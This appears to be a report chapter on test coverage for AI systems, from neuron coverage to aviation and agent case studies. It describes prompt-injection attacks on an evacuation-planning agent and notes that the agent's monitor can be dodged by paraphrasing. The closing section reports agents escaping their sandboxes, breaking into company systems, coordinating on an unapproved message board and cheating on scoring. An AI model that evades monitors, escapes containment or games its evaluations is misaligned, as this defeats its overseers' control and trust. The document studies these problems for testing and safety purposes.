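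Kim and colleagues also object to how researchers evaluate coverage scores. The evaluation of NLC assumed that ordinary test images should score higher than images altered slightly to push the network towards a mistake, but not far enough to cause one. When Kim and colleagues tried both kinds on 101 mutant networks, the ordinary images killed 44 and the altered ones killed 46. The difference is tiny, but it does not support the assumption that the ordinary images are the stronger test set.

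### Typing mistakes in a language model's input

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage criteria on transformer language models with up to 7 billion parameters. For the classification tasks, they started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two slightly altered copies of each, one that the model still classified correctly and one that it got wrong. For example, a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing gave the right answer when "How" became "Htow", but the wrong one when "medicine" became "medicwne".

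If coverage reflects the ability to reveal errors, adding the second kind of copy should raise coverage much more than adding the first. The table shows the average increase for decoder-only models, the type used in most chatbots.

| Criterion | Increase from harmless changes | Increase from changes that cause errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 points | 4.1 points |
| K-multisection coverage, 100 sections | 3.8 points | 4.2 points |
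| Boundary coverage | 21.6 points | 22.1 points |

The first row has the largest difference that Ren and colleagues found for any criterion or type of model. Their average difference was about 0.3 percentage points. Coverage rose mainly because the texts were new, whether or not the model got them wrong.

The scores were better at measuring variety. In 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks, coverage was higher for 5,000 different texts than for sets made of slightly altered copies of a few texts. It was also higher for sets with a better balance between categories in 30 of 33 comparisons. Ren and colleagues then used coverage to guide the search for texts that cause errors, but this found only slightly more of them (the paper gives the increase as both 3.35% and 4.56%).

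Even the basic score depends heavily on its threshold. The same texts covered 97% of Llama 2's neurons at a threshold of 0.25, 60% at 0.5 and 37% at 0.75. Ren and colleagues also averaged each neuron's output over the whole text, which could hide its response to one important word, such as the "not" in "I did not receive the parcel". The online shop could measure neuron coverage only if it had access to its model's internals, which companies that rent a model usually lack.

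### Counting combinations in compressed pictures

Testers can also measure coverage of the data without looking inside the network they are testing. Byun and colleagues propose manifold combination coverage, which has four steps:

1. Train a second network, the encoder, to compress each picture into d numbers, from which a decoder can approximately reconstruct it. The space of these numbers is the latent space.
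2. Divide the range of each number into k intervals that each contain the same share of the training pictures.
3. Use the encoder to place every test picture in one of the kᵈ cells.
4. Divide the number of cells that contain a test picture by kᵈ.

Dividing each of two numbers into ten intervals gives 100 cells, so a test set that reaches 35 of them has 35% coverage. Near-duplicates usually fall in the same cell and don't raise coverage. The decoder can produce a picture from an empty cell to show the tester what is missing.

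Some cells may be empty because their combinations of values are rare in real pictures. Suppose one number tracks the brightness of the sky and the other the brightness of the road. The two usually rise together, so few real pictures show a dark sky over a bright road. The denominator still includes those cells, which is much the same mistake as counting the bus's forbidden combinations.

Byun and colleagues compared their score with several neuron-based scores on nine networks and three datasets of handwritten digits, small pictures of objects and views from a car. Test sets built with their score had a more balanced mix of content and revealed nearly as many failures as those built with the neuron-based scores. But the results varied greatly with the dataset, the network and the settings. The test sets improved markedly when a separate method first sorted the candidate pictures, putting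 the most promising ones at the front.

In *Input Distribution Coverage*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) use a variational autoencoder, whose training pushes the latent values towards independent bell-shaped distributions. They use these distributions to calculate which combinations of values are realistic, and leave the rest out of the denominator. They also filter out unrealistic test images before calculating the score, which is the t-way coverage of the remaining intervals.

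Their example uses pictures of simple shapes with 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels. The autoencoder compressed each picture into six numbers. Five corresponded to horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape, and the sixth carried no information. If a tester divides each of the five useful numbers into ten intervals, there are 1,000 pairs of intervals to cover, compared with more than 8 million pairs of pixels even before dividing the pixel values into intervals.

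In experiments on three datasets, Dola and colleagues found that coverage rose with the number of test inputs that revealed faults, though many of those inputs may reveal the same fault. Coverage also responded more to differences between test sets than neuron-based scores did, which makes it a better measure of variety.

### Can the encoder find fog?

Dola and colleagues argue that a latent space can represent variety that no single training picture contains, even though the encoder learns only from those pictures. Suppose the bus's training pictures include rain by day and dry nights, but no rainy nights. If the encoder has learned separate numbers for rain and darkness, rainy nights have their own cell. That cell is empty, and the decoder can generate a rough picture of what belongs there.

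If no training picture contains fog, however, the encoder can't learn a number for it, so there is no fog cell to show up as empty. A foggy test picture may land in the cell for bright, low-contrast scenes and count as an ordinary success. The filter may instead reject it as unrealistic, since it learned what is realistic from the same data. People can also leave fog off a list of labels, as Sahu and Carlan did with their railway pictures. An encoder saves people the work of writing such a list, but it can't add a condition that both they and the data left out.

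Testers can't easily check for this either. Dola and colleagues note that no method can yet accurately count or identify the features in a latent space. In their example, the numbers match the features neatly partly because the dataset's makers designed it to have exactly five features. For a real domain, somebody still has to compare the data with an independent source, such as weather records for the town where the bus will run.

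### Ninety failures or one

A correlation also depends on how researchers count failures. Suppose the bus's detector misses the same pedestrian in 90 consecutive frames of one test video. In a second test set, it misses five pedestrians, one each in fog, in low sun, behind an umbrella, in a wheelchair and in a carnival costume. If the second set has higher coverage, coverage will seem to predict fewer failures when researchers count every miss (5 against 90), but more when they count kinds of failure (five against one).

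Researchers can usually count the faults in an ordinary program by counting repairs. If two failing tests pass after the same change to the code, they probably revealed the same fault. This method doesn't work for a neural network, because retraining may remove several kinds of mistake at once. Byun and colleagues distinguish between confusing a mule with a donkey and mistaking a donkey for a cat in a tampered picture. These mistakes need different remedies, and a test set that is good at finding one kind may be poor at finding the other.

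The choice of faults matters just as much. Kim and colleagues observe that studies of neuron coverage have relied mainly on adversarial examples, and they know of almost no evaluations on ordinary inputs that a network gets wrong. They recommend comparing scores on real faults from developers' work, but no comprehensive collection of these exists yet. Studies of ordinary programs are also limited to faults that somebody planted or found.

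Correlation studies are therefore better at refuting a general claim than at establishing one. The experiment by Harel-Canada and colleagues is enough to show that raising neuron coverage doesn't always improve a test set. A strong positive correlation would support using a score only for similar systems, tests and faults, and the bus's operator couldn't use it to predict the failure rate at 95% coverage.

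Coverage of ordinary code can help a developer choose tests even if it doesn't correlate with fault detection. If no test has run the line that unlocks the doors, she knows to write one that does. Byun and colleagues doubt that neuron coverage helps in this way, because it is unclear what a developer should do about a neuron that no test has activated.

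## Case studies that measure coverage, from collision avoidance to a language-model agent

Coverage of the operational design domain is easier to act on than neuron coverage, because an empty bin describes an untested situation that a tester can set up and run. In 2026, researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) counted the empty bins for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Another group sampled scenarios for a language-model agent that plans medical evacuations, where the laws of motion do not limit what the agent can do next.

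### What Europe's aviation regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations for trained models in a 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work with a person as a team. The paper lists objectives and the kinds of evidence that would meet them, and four of its items concern coverage.

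| Item | What the developer should show |
|---|---|
| DM-07-1 | The data are complete for the ODD |
| DM-07-2 | The data are independent samples with the right distribution |
| DM-08 | The test data cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness" |
| LM-16 | The evaluation of the trained model covers all pairs of ODD parameters |

To assess completeness, EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes with one dimension per parameter and counting the data points in each box. It doesn't specify how small the boxes should be or how many points each one needs. It adds, citing the MLEAP research project, that developers have to assess completeness case by case, usually with a lot of expert judgement. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* proposes a grid for choosing among the available methods.

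The DLR studies use EASA's 2024 concept paper, which isn't law and is no longer the latest guidance. EASA released a newer concept paper in June 2026 that adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. No regulation is final yet. EASA published its first proposed AI regulations, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, according to Unmanned Airspace. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual fields of aviation.

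### From 55 million states to 76,416

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) turns DM-08 into a calculation. Its example is VerticalCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend. Julian and Kochenderfer proved a minimum separation for this system. The VerticalCAS domain has five parameters. The "intruder" is the other aircraft.

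| Parameter | Range | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder's altitude relative to the pilot's aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 |
| Vertical rate of the pilot's aircraft | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 |
| Vertical rate of the intruder | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 |
| Previous advisory | Nine possible instructions | 9 |

Multiplying the numbers of bins gives 55,296,000 combinations, which Stefani and colleagues call states. They remove the irrelevant states and require at least one test in each of the rest. That is a strict reading of DM-08, since "the necessary level" could also mean less coverage.

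They first fold two parameters, which means giving each a single bin. This leaves 192,000 states. They then remove encounters that can't end in a near collision, which they define as a vertical gap of no more than 100 ft at the closest approach.

The limit on altitude follows from the aircraft's vertical speed. The intruder flies level in all their scenarios, so only the pilot's aircraft can change the gap, by at most 3,200 ft/min or 53.3 ft/s. With τ seconds left, it can close at most 53.3τ ft. A gap of h ft can therefore shrink to 100 ft in time only if

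|h| ≤ 100 + 53.3τ.

With 10 s left, the limit is 633 ft, so two aircraft 700 ft apart vertically can't come within 100 ft of each other. With more than about 26 s left, the limit exceeds 1,500 ft, so every altitude in the domain stays relevant. The formula is cautious because it leaves out the time the aircraft takes to reach its full vertical rate.

The second constraint removes diverging encounters, in which the pilot's aircraft is below the intruder and descending, or above it and climbing. The table shows the count at each step. The study gives the first, third and last totals, and the other two follow from its bins and altitude formula.

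| Step | States left | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 55,296,000 | |
| Fold the previous advisory | 6,144,000 | 9 |
| Fold the intruder's vertical rate | 192,000 | 32 |
| Apply the altitude limit | 152,832 | 1.26 |
| Remove diverging encounters | 76,416 | 2 |

Of the 76,416 states, the existing simulations had reached 2,001, or 2.62%.

Keeping only the bins whose midpoints satisfy the altitude limit reproduces the published total exactly. But this rule removes some bins that lie partly within the limit. Keeping those too would give 77,504 states, so the published count omits 1,088 combinations from which a near collision is still possible. Stefani and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their result when they say that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination. Testing the corners of each bin instead of its midpoint would fix this.

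### Folding saved more than physics did

Folding, based on a decision about what to test, divided the number of states by 288. The two constraints, based on the motion of the aircraft, together divided it by 2.5.

The study does not treat the intruder's vertical rate as a separate variable because the intruder stays level in all the recorded flights. This narrows the domain, so the coverage score does not apply to an intruder that climbs or descends. If both aircraft can change altitude, the vertical gap between them can close at up to 107 ft/s. The altitude limit then reaches 1,500 ft with 13 s left, so physics rules out even fewer states.

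The previous advisory is the system's own memory, which VerticalCAS uses to keep its advice from flipping back and forth. Stefani and colleagues fold it because they want to know whether tests cover the geometry of the encounter, and the advisory isn't part of that geometry. But two encounters with the same geometry can call for different advice if the pilot is already climbing on the system's instructions in one and has had no instruction in the other. Julian and Kochenderfer found that, with slow pilots, the networks kept switching between "climb" and "descend". After folding, a single test with any of the nine previous advisories fills the bin for all of them, so tests could reach 100% coverage without ever including a reversal.

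Restoring the previous advisory would raise the target from 76,416 to 687,744 states. The simulations covered between 0.01% and 0.11% of the original 55 million states, depending on how many previous advisories occurred in each bin.

LM-16 would let testers keep both folded parameters. The five parameters have 19,280 pairs of bins, and covering them takes at least 6,000 tests, because altitude and time alone form 6,000 pairs. But the danger in an encounter depends on at least three parameters together, namely the gap, the rate at which it closes and the time left, so a set of tests could contain every pair and still include few of the encounters that matter most. A sensible target for this system lies between the pairs in LM-16 and the complete list, perhaps every combination of those three parameters with pairs for the rest.

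### Diverging encounters and wrong advice

Removing diverging encounters halves the number of states, whereas the altitude limit alone removes only a fifth. Stefani and colleagues consider diverging encounters non-critical because the gap between the aircraft keeps growing. That is true if both aircraft continue as they are, but VerticalCAS is designed to make pilots change how fast they climb or descend.

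Suppose the pilot's aircraft is 200 ft below the intruder and descending at 600 ft/min, 20 s before it passes the intruder. If it keeps descending, it will pass 400 ft below. If the network wrongly advises a climb and the aircraft climbs at 600 ft/min, it will gain 200 ft in those 20 s, ignoring the time it takes to reverse, and reach the intruder's altitude. The system will have turned a safe encounter into a collision, and the tests don't include this starting point because the method removed it.

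Excluding these encounters therefore assumes that the advice in them is right, or at least harmless, which the tests ought to check. Once the aircraft starts to climb, it is converging again, and the remaining bins include that situation. Tests there would show whether the network corrects its mistake, but not whether it makes the mistake. An easy remedy would be to keep diverging encounters in which the aircraft could still turn back and reach the intruder in time.

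The rule also unexpectedly lowered coverage. Before the constraints, the simulations had filled 6,455 of 192,000 bins, or 3.36%. The constraints removed 60% of all bins but 69% of the filled ones. Many of the filled bins they removed probably came from flights in which the system had already steered the aircraft away from each other.

### Why two million rows filled so few bins

The simulations produced 1.97 million rows of data, an average of about 26 for each of the 76,416 states. Independent samples drawn uniformly from those states would have covered all of them with less than half as many rows.

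The estimate works as follows. Let N be the number of bins. If k of them are still empty, the next sample lands in an empty one with probability k/N, so filling one more takes N/k samples on average. Adding this up from the first bin to the last gives

N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) ≈ N × (ln N + 0.577).

For N = 76,416, ln N is 11.24 and the result is about 900,000 samples. Most of these samples are spent on the last few bins. Filling the last bin takes 76,416 samples, more than the 53,000 needed to fill the first half of the bins. Even if the 1.97 million samples had been spread evenly over all 192,000 states, including the irrelevant ones, only about three of the relevant bins would have stayed empty.

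The rows weren't independent, because the simulator logs each flight repeatedly as it proceeds. If it records ten rows a second, an aircraft that stays level 200 ft below the intruder for the last 60 seconds produces 600 rows but fills only 60 bins, since only the time changes. A second flight with nearly the same start fills the same 60 bins.

The flights were also similar. They began about 55 seconds before the closest approach, and at about 30 seconds the aircraft started to follow the system's advice and settled at one of a few vertical rates. Most of the recorded altitudes are within 500 ft of the intruder's, and many rows were recorded after the two aircraft had passed each other. Nobody had designed these simulations to cover the domain, so the low score is expected and isn't a criticism of VerticalCAS.

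A count of rows, miles or test cases is therefore a poor measure of coverage. Under DM-07-2, samples should be independent, and the number of independent samples in these data is much closer to the number of flights than to 1.97 million.

The list of the 74,415 empty bins is the more useful result, because Stefani and colleagues can translate each bin into the starting conditions of a new simulation. If every new flight filled 60 empty bins, about 1,240 flights would fill them all, but the team didn't run these flights. The team also points out that a bin counts as covered after one test, whatever the system did in it, which meets only the first of Voas's three conditions for revealing a fault.

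The full method also merges related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, and uses statistics where no formula connects two parameters. VerticalCAS didn't need these steps, but a domain for road vehicles would, and its reduction would depend much less on kinematics. For this reason, Stefani and colleagues call their case a proof of concept.

### Measuring whether the proportions are right

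In a companion study, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) assess how representative the simulated flights are by comparing them with a target distribution for each parameter. They recommend taking the target from real flights. If there are none, they recommend trying reference simulations, then a physical argument, then expert judgement.

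They use two measures. To illustrate them, suppose the driverless bus runs equally often in every season, but its developers did most of their test drives in summer. Let p be a season's target share and q its share of the tests.

| | Summer | Spring | Autumn | Winter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target p | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Tests q | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 |
| p × ln(p/q) | −0.118 | −0.046 | 0.056 | 0.229 | 0.122 |
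| (q − p)²/p | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The third row sums to 0.122, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows fastest in conditions that the target distribution includes but the tests hardly cover. Winter contributes the most here.

If there were no winter drives, the formula would divide by zero. The DLR team avoids this by giving every empty bin a share of one in a million. With the missing winter drives moved to autumn, the divergence is 2.9 using that share, but it would be 4.6 using one in a billion. The result therefore depends on an arbitrary number whenever a bin is empty.

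The other measure, Cramér's V, is the square root of the last row's total, or √0.20 = 0.45. It comes from the chi-squared test that EASA mentions. The test statistic χ² is V² multiplied by the number of samples, so it grows with more data even if the mismatch stays the same. Suppose the share of each season is off by 0.2 percentage points. With 100 drives χ² is 0.006, and with 2 million it is 128. Anything above 7.8 counts as a mismatch at the usual 5% level, even though a difference of 0.2 points is too small to matter in practice. An earlier project by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace ran into a related problem when the test rejected data that looked like a good match. Dividing χ² by the number of samples removes the effect of sample size, which is why Stefani and colleagues prefer V.

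The table shows their results for VerticalCAS. The ranges differ somewhat from those in the first study.

| Parameter | Target | Bins filled | Divergence | Published V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.0382 (fail) | 0.1682 (good) |
| Own vertical rate | Normal | 64.35% | 1.5507 (fail) | 0.2357 (moderate) |
| Time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |

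The data reach nearly 90% of the altitude bins but still fail on divergence, because the simulated aircraft cluster around the intruder's altitude while the target distribution spreads them up to 2,800 ft above and below it. In the first study, which counted combinations of parameters, the same kind of data filled only 2.6% of the relevant bins.

Stefani and colleagues chose the thresholds for these ratings themselves, since EASA gives none. A divergence below 0.15 counts as good and one of 0.5 or more as a fail. The corresponding limits for V, adapted from a convention in behavioural statistics, are 0.2 and 0.4. The two scales are inconsistent, because for small mismatches the divergence is roughly V²/2, so a V of 0.4 corresponds to a divergence of about 0.08. The bus's test drives would rate "good" by divergence (0.12) but "fail" by V (0.45).

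On the DLR data the disagreement is reversed, with V giving better ratings than the divergence, which suggests an error in the published values of V. By the study's own formulas, a divergence of 1.04 requires a V of at least 0.3, which would rate as "poor". The published V for time to closest approach also conflicts with the reported test result. A V of 0.0013 with 1.97 million rows implies a χ² of about 3. For 100 bins, perfectly matched random data would typically give about 99, so 3 would pass the test easily. Yet the study reports that the test rejected this parameter for every number of bins.

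Dividing V by an extra √99, the square root of one less than the number of bins, would explain both discrepancies. If this happened, the correct V for altitude is about 1.7, and altitude clearly fails on both measures. These three parameters would then give much less support to the study's conclusion that the two measures capture different aspects of a mismatch.

A fail can mean that the target distribution is poor rather than the test data, and the measures can't distinguish between the two. Stefani and colleagues chose the normal distribution for altitude from expert judgement, and they acknowledge that real encounters may cluster near small altitude differences, as their simulations do. A tester of a collision-avoidance system also has good reason to simulate more close encounters than pilots meet in practice.

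The comparison also treats each parameter separately, so a test set for the bus could match the targets for rain and darkness without containing any rainy nights. Matching all combinations would require a joint target distribution, which would involve the same guesswork as Wiesbrock's railway model.

In the companion study, developers first make the data representative and then look for missing combinations, because adding data to fix the proportions would change which combinations are present. But filling 74,415 rare bins would also distort the proportions developers had just checked. They can avoid having to repeat the checks by keeping a separate test set for each purpose.

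### Clusters, spheres and micro-domains

Stefani and colleagues review several alternatives to counting boxes for measuring coverage of a set of parameters. Most of these alternatives avoid listing every combination.

*Operational Design Domain-Driven Coverage for the Safety Argumentation of Automated Vehicles* (Weissensteiner et al., 2023) uses k-means clustering to reduce the number of scenarios to test. The algorithm places k centres among the scenarios, assigns each scenario to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its group. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Testers can then run a few scenarios from each group instead of all of them. Stefani and colleagues object that the method doesn't account for interactions between parameters. The method also depends on the uniformity hypothesis, which fails at thresholds such as the bus's 20 m.

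*Coverage-Driven Synthetic Data Generation for Machine Learning Assurance* (Hirschle et al., 2024) compares geometric measures of coverage. One measures the smallest convex region that contains all the tests. Four tests at the corners of a square domain then give 100% coverage, and tests in the middle add nothing. Another draws a sphere around each test and counts everything inside it as covered. In a square with sides of 1, ten circles of radius 0.1 have a total area of 0.31. With a radius of 0.2, the total is 1.26, or 126% coverage, because the circles overlap or extend past the edge.

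Hirschle and colleagues prefer density estimation, which adds up bell-shaped curves similar to those that Christensen and colleagues used to derive a domain from recordings. Places where the sum is low need more tests. The method works better with many parameters and shows where the gaps are, but the results depend on the width of the curves, much as they depend on the radius when spheres are used. Because the method has no bins, it also lacks the plain list of combinations that makes the DLR method easy to audit.

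*Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions Using Generic Volumes in Micro-Operational Design Domains* (Schäfer and Cichon, 2025) splits the domain into small sub-domains and builds the argument for completeness from these. It represents other road users as generic volumes, so testers don't have to list every kind of vehicle. For the bus, a micro-domain might be one junction, and a single box could stand for a car or a delivery van. Generic volumes suit tests of the software that plans a path around the boxes. They would do little to test the network that finds the boxes in a camera image, because a white van and a dark car of the same size look different on camera.

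Statistical models of how parameters vary together can also show which combinations are unlikely. Höhndorf and colleagues (2024) used such models to concentrate verification on realistic conditions. Stefani and colleagues point out that this doesn't reduce the number of combinations to cover if every one is required regardless of its likelihood. It helps only if the certification authority agrees to leave out the improbable ones, but a collision-avoidance system may be needed precisely for an encounter that occurs once in a million flights.

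All these methods need a small set of numbers that describe the situation, and most also need a meaningful way to measure the distance between two situations. VerticalCAS has both, but neither is available for an agent that reads messages and uses tools.

### An agent that plans evacuations

In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) simulate an agent that organises the evacuation of military casualties. The agent calls tools to request helicopters, pick landing zones and share medical records. A separate program, the monitor, checks each call before the tool carries it out. Most of the experiments test this monitor with prepared sequences of calls, known as traces.

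The agent has to follow rules such as these:

- an aircraft with the protective medical marking may carry nothing but medical cargo
- casualty records may go only to approved facilities
- an urgent casualty must be on the way within an hour

A single action rarely breaks the rules. In one example, the agent requests the medical marking, plans a route across the front line, changes the cargo list and crosses the line. Each call is permissible by itself, but the flight is a violation because of the ammunition, which is mentioned only in the free text of the cargo list. Tests that use every tool at least once could reach 100% tool coverage without including this sequence. With ten tools, there are 10,000 possible sequences of four calls, even before counting variations in their text.

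Physics limited which states could follow from the current one in VerticalCAS, but a single tool call can change which states the evacuation agent can reach. If the agent opens a data channel to a partner organisation, records can then go to places they couldn't reach before. A formula like 100 + 53.3τ can't rule out those places in advance, although fixed permissions on the tools could.

Kekatos and colleagues began with nine attacks and nine harmless traces written by hand. The monitor missed none of the attacks, but nine is too few to conclude much from that. They therefore built a generator with seven families of scenarios, each based on one of their attack designs. It varies these factors at random:

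- which data channels exist
- the distance from the landing zone to a threat, and whether terrain hides it
- the width of the safe corridor
- the timing of clearances and other approvals
- the delay between the casualty report and the launch, on both sides of the deadline
- how much personal information a summary contains
- whether a change to the cargo breaks a rule
- where harmless extra calls appear in the sequence

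A harmless trace comes from the same family as an attack and differs from it only in the factor that decides whether the agent breaks a rule. This is a good design because a monitor can't pass by reacting to something incidental, and because the tests come in pairs on either side of a boundary, much like those at the bus's 20 m threshold.

The generated traces soon exposed a mistake that the 18 handwritten traces had missed. The monitor looked up approvals under the partner's name in one place and under the partner's data domain in another. The handwritten attack contained no approval, so both lookups failed and the monitor correctly refused it. The generated harmless traces contained approvals, and the monitor wrongly refused all 33 that opened a permitted channel. Kekatos and colleagues fixed the mistake before producing the results below.

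| Test of the monitor | Sample | Errors | 95% interval for the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten attacks | 9 | 0 missed | 0–29.9% |
| Generated attacks | About 210 | 0 missed | 0–1.8% |
| Generated harmless traces | About 190 | 0 refused | 0–2.0% |
| Missions with a scripted planner | 400 | 0 violations | 0–1.0% |
| Missions with a language model under attack | 12 | 0 violations | 0–24.2% |

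The intervals use Wilson's method, which gives an upper limit of 3.84/(n + 3.84) for n trials without an error. This is slightly higher than 3/n for large samples because the interval is two-sided. The study reports 400 generated traces in total, and working backwards from the two intervals gives the split of about 210 and 190.

A second set of 400 traces, about moving military supplies, gave the same results. Kekatos and colleagues made those scenarios by copying the medical ones and changing the names and places, so they rightly do not count the two sets as 800 independent tests.

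### How much the 400 traces cover

The limit of 1.8% applies only to attacks that the generator might produce. The 210 attacks belong to seven families, and the monitor combines three checks. When Kekatos and colleagues used only one check, it missed between 71.4% and 85.4% of the attacks. Those figures are close to five sevenths and six sevenths, which suggests that a check usually catches all of a family or none of it. If so, the 210 attacks provide little more information than seven would. If the seven families were a random sample of all possible kinds of attack, catching every attack would still be compatible with missing up to 35% of those kinds. They aren't a random sample, because the people who designed the monitor also designed the attacks.

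The study acknowledges this limitation and claims robustness only to variation around known attacks. Its denominator leaves out kinds of attack that nobody thought of. It also leaves out most ways of wording a message, because the monitor recognises suspicious text by a fixed list of cues, which an attacker can avoid by paraphrasing.

Only 12 missions per condition used an actual language model, a small version of Llama 3.2. Without the monitor, the model broke a rule in 6 of the 12 missions in which an attacker had planted an instruction, and in 1 of the 12 without an attack. These missions show that the monitor works with calls that a model produces, but they can't show how many of the situations a model might create appear in the 400 traces.

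The scripted planner's missions vary in four yes-or-no factors, such as whether the nearest facility is a permitted one and whether an approval already exists. That makes 16 combinations, and 400 random missions almost certainly include them all unless some values are very rare. Coverage of this domain is therefore close to 100%, compared with 2.62% for VerticalCAS. The difference comes almost entirely from the denominators, and the planner's is only 16 because its domain definition leaves out nearly everything else that could vary.

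Ren and colleagues measured the coverage of neurons inside language models, but coverage of an agent's situations is harder to define. The online shop could combine the two approaches in these case studies. It can count the conditions that its refund tool depends on:

- a refund below €50, of exactly €50 or just above it
- an order delivered 30 or 31 days ago
- the customer's own order or someone else's
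- with or without an employee's approval
- with or without an earlier refund in the same chat
- English or German

The listed conditions give 96 combinations. For each one, the shop can draw ten real customer messages at random and adapt them to the conditions, which makes 960 chats. These chats cover 100% of the listed conditions, with ten different wordings for each combination.

The two parts of the test set support different claims. The shop can say that it tested every combination of the six conditions. It can't say much about how reliably the model handles any one of them, because ten chats without a mistake are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. It also can't use the overall result as a failure rate for ordinary business, since half of the test chats involve someone else's order and very few real ones do.

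## What deployed systems show about leaving the tested domain

The shop's 960 chats cover every condition on its list, but customers will bring situations that nobody listed. When a system fails in service, at least one part of the coverage claim was usually wrong. The table shows four ways the claim could be wrong for the driverless bus.

| What was wrong | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Developers misdescribed the domain | Nobody listed a person lying in the road | Add the condition |
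| Nobody tested a described condition | The nine tests leave out a pedestrian on a rainy night | Add the test |
| Testers misjudged a result | The bus brakes late, but the oracle looks only for collisions | Fix the oracle |
| The system left its domain | The bus keeps driving in a cloudburst | Detect the departure and respond to it |

Outsiders can rarely be sure which of these applies, because companies report what failed but seldom what they had tested.

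### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked hard and steered right but still hit the pedestrian. It stopped, then dragged the pedestrian forward while trying to pull over.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the company's software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The software decided whether to pull over or stay still based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Suppose testers had divided these factors into three kinds of road user, two impact locations and two levels of severity. They could have tested all 12 combinations using only upright people and missed the error, which could occur when a pedestrian was low on the ground. The most likely explanation is therefore that the domain description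 omitted this condition, although Cruise may have listed it and never tested it.

Once the engineers knew what to look for, they spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations, and estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is rare for one car but not for a large fleet. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was driving about two million miles a week in late 2025, according to The Independent's *Waymo under investigation after report self-driving taxis didn’t stop for school bus*. At that mileage, an event this rare would happen once every 5 to 50 weeks.

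Cruise paused its driverless fleet and recalled the software on 950 vehicles. Cruise reported that a car with the updated software would have stayed still in the October collision.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo described the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

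Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way and should move. Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

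School buses were part of the domain, since the software had a feature for them. Either Waymo didn't test encounters with them thoroughly enough on the new release, or its tests accepted the wrong behaviour. A test oracle that checks only for collisions would have passed all 12 cited cars.

The violations continued after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on one of them. On 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and queried a remote assistant about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Because the software had stopped the car and requested help, a test of the software alone might have counted this as a success.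 The domain of the whole service has to include the assistant, who may give a wrong answer.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it had collected happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

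The violations may also have had more than one cause from the start. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any of them happened before the August release, the recall doesn't explain it.

### Agents that left their test environments

Software agents have also acted outside their permitted scope. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, in an environment that OpenAI described as secure in its technical report on the incident. The agents were not supposed to be able to reach the internet or communicate with agents working on other tasks, but they did both. They also broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models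 and datasets.

Three investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a post with the same title that about 1,200 agents used an unapproved message board.

These agents left their domain, and OpenAI's account suggests that tasks its models had never solved deserved their own tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. Testers could include impossible tasks and check whether an agent gives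 up or starts looking for a way out of its domain.

The problem would not have shown up in the scores, because most agents had found the right answer by cheating and OpenAI's scoring program didn't check how they got it.

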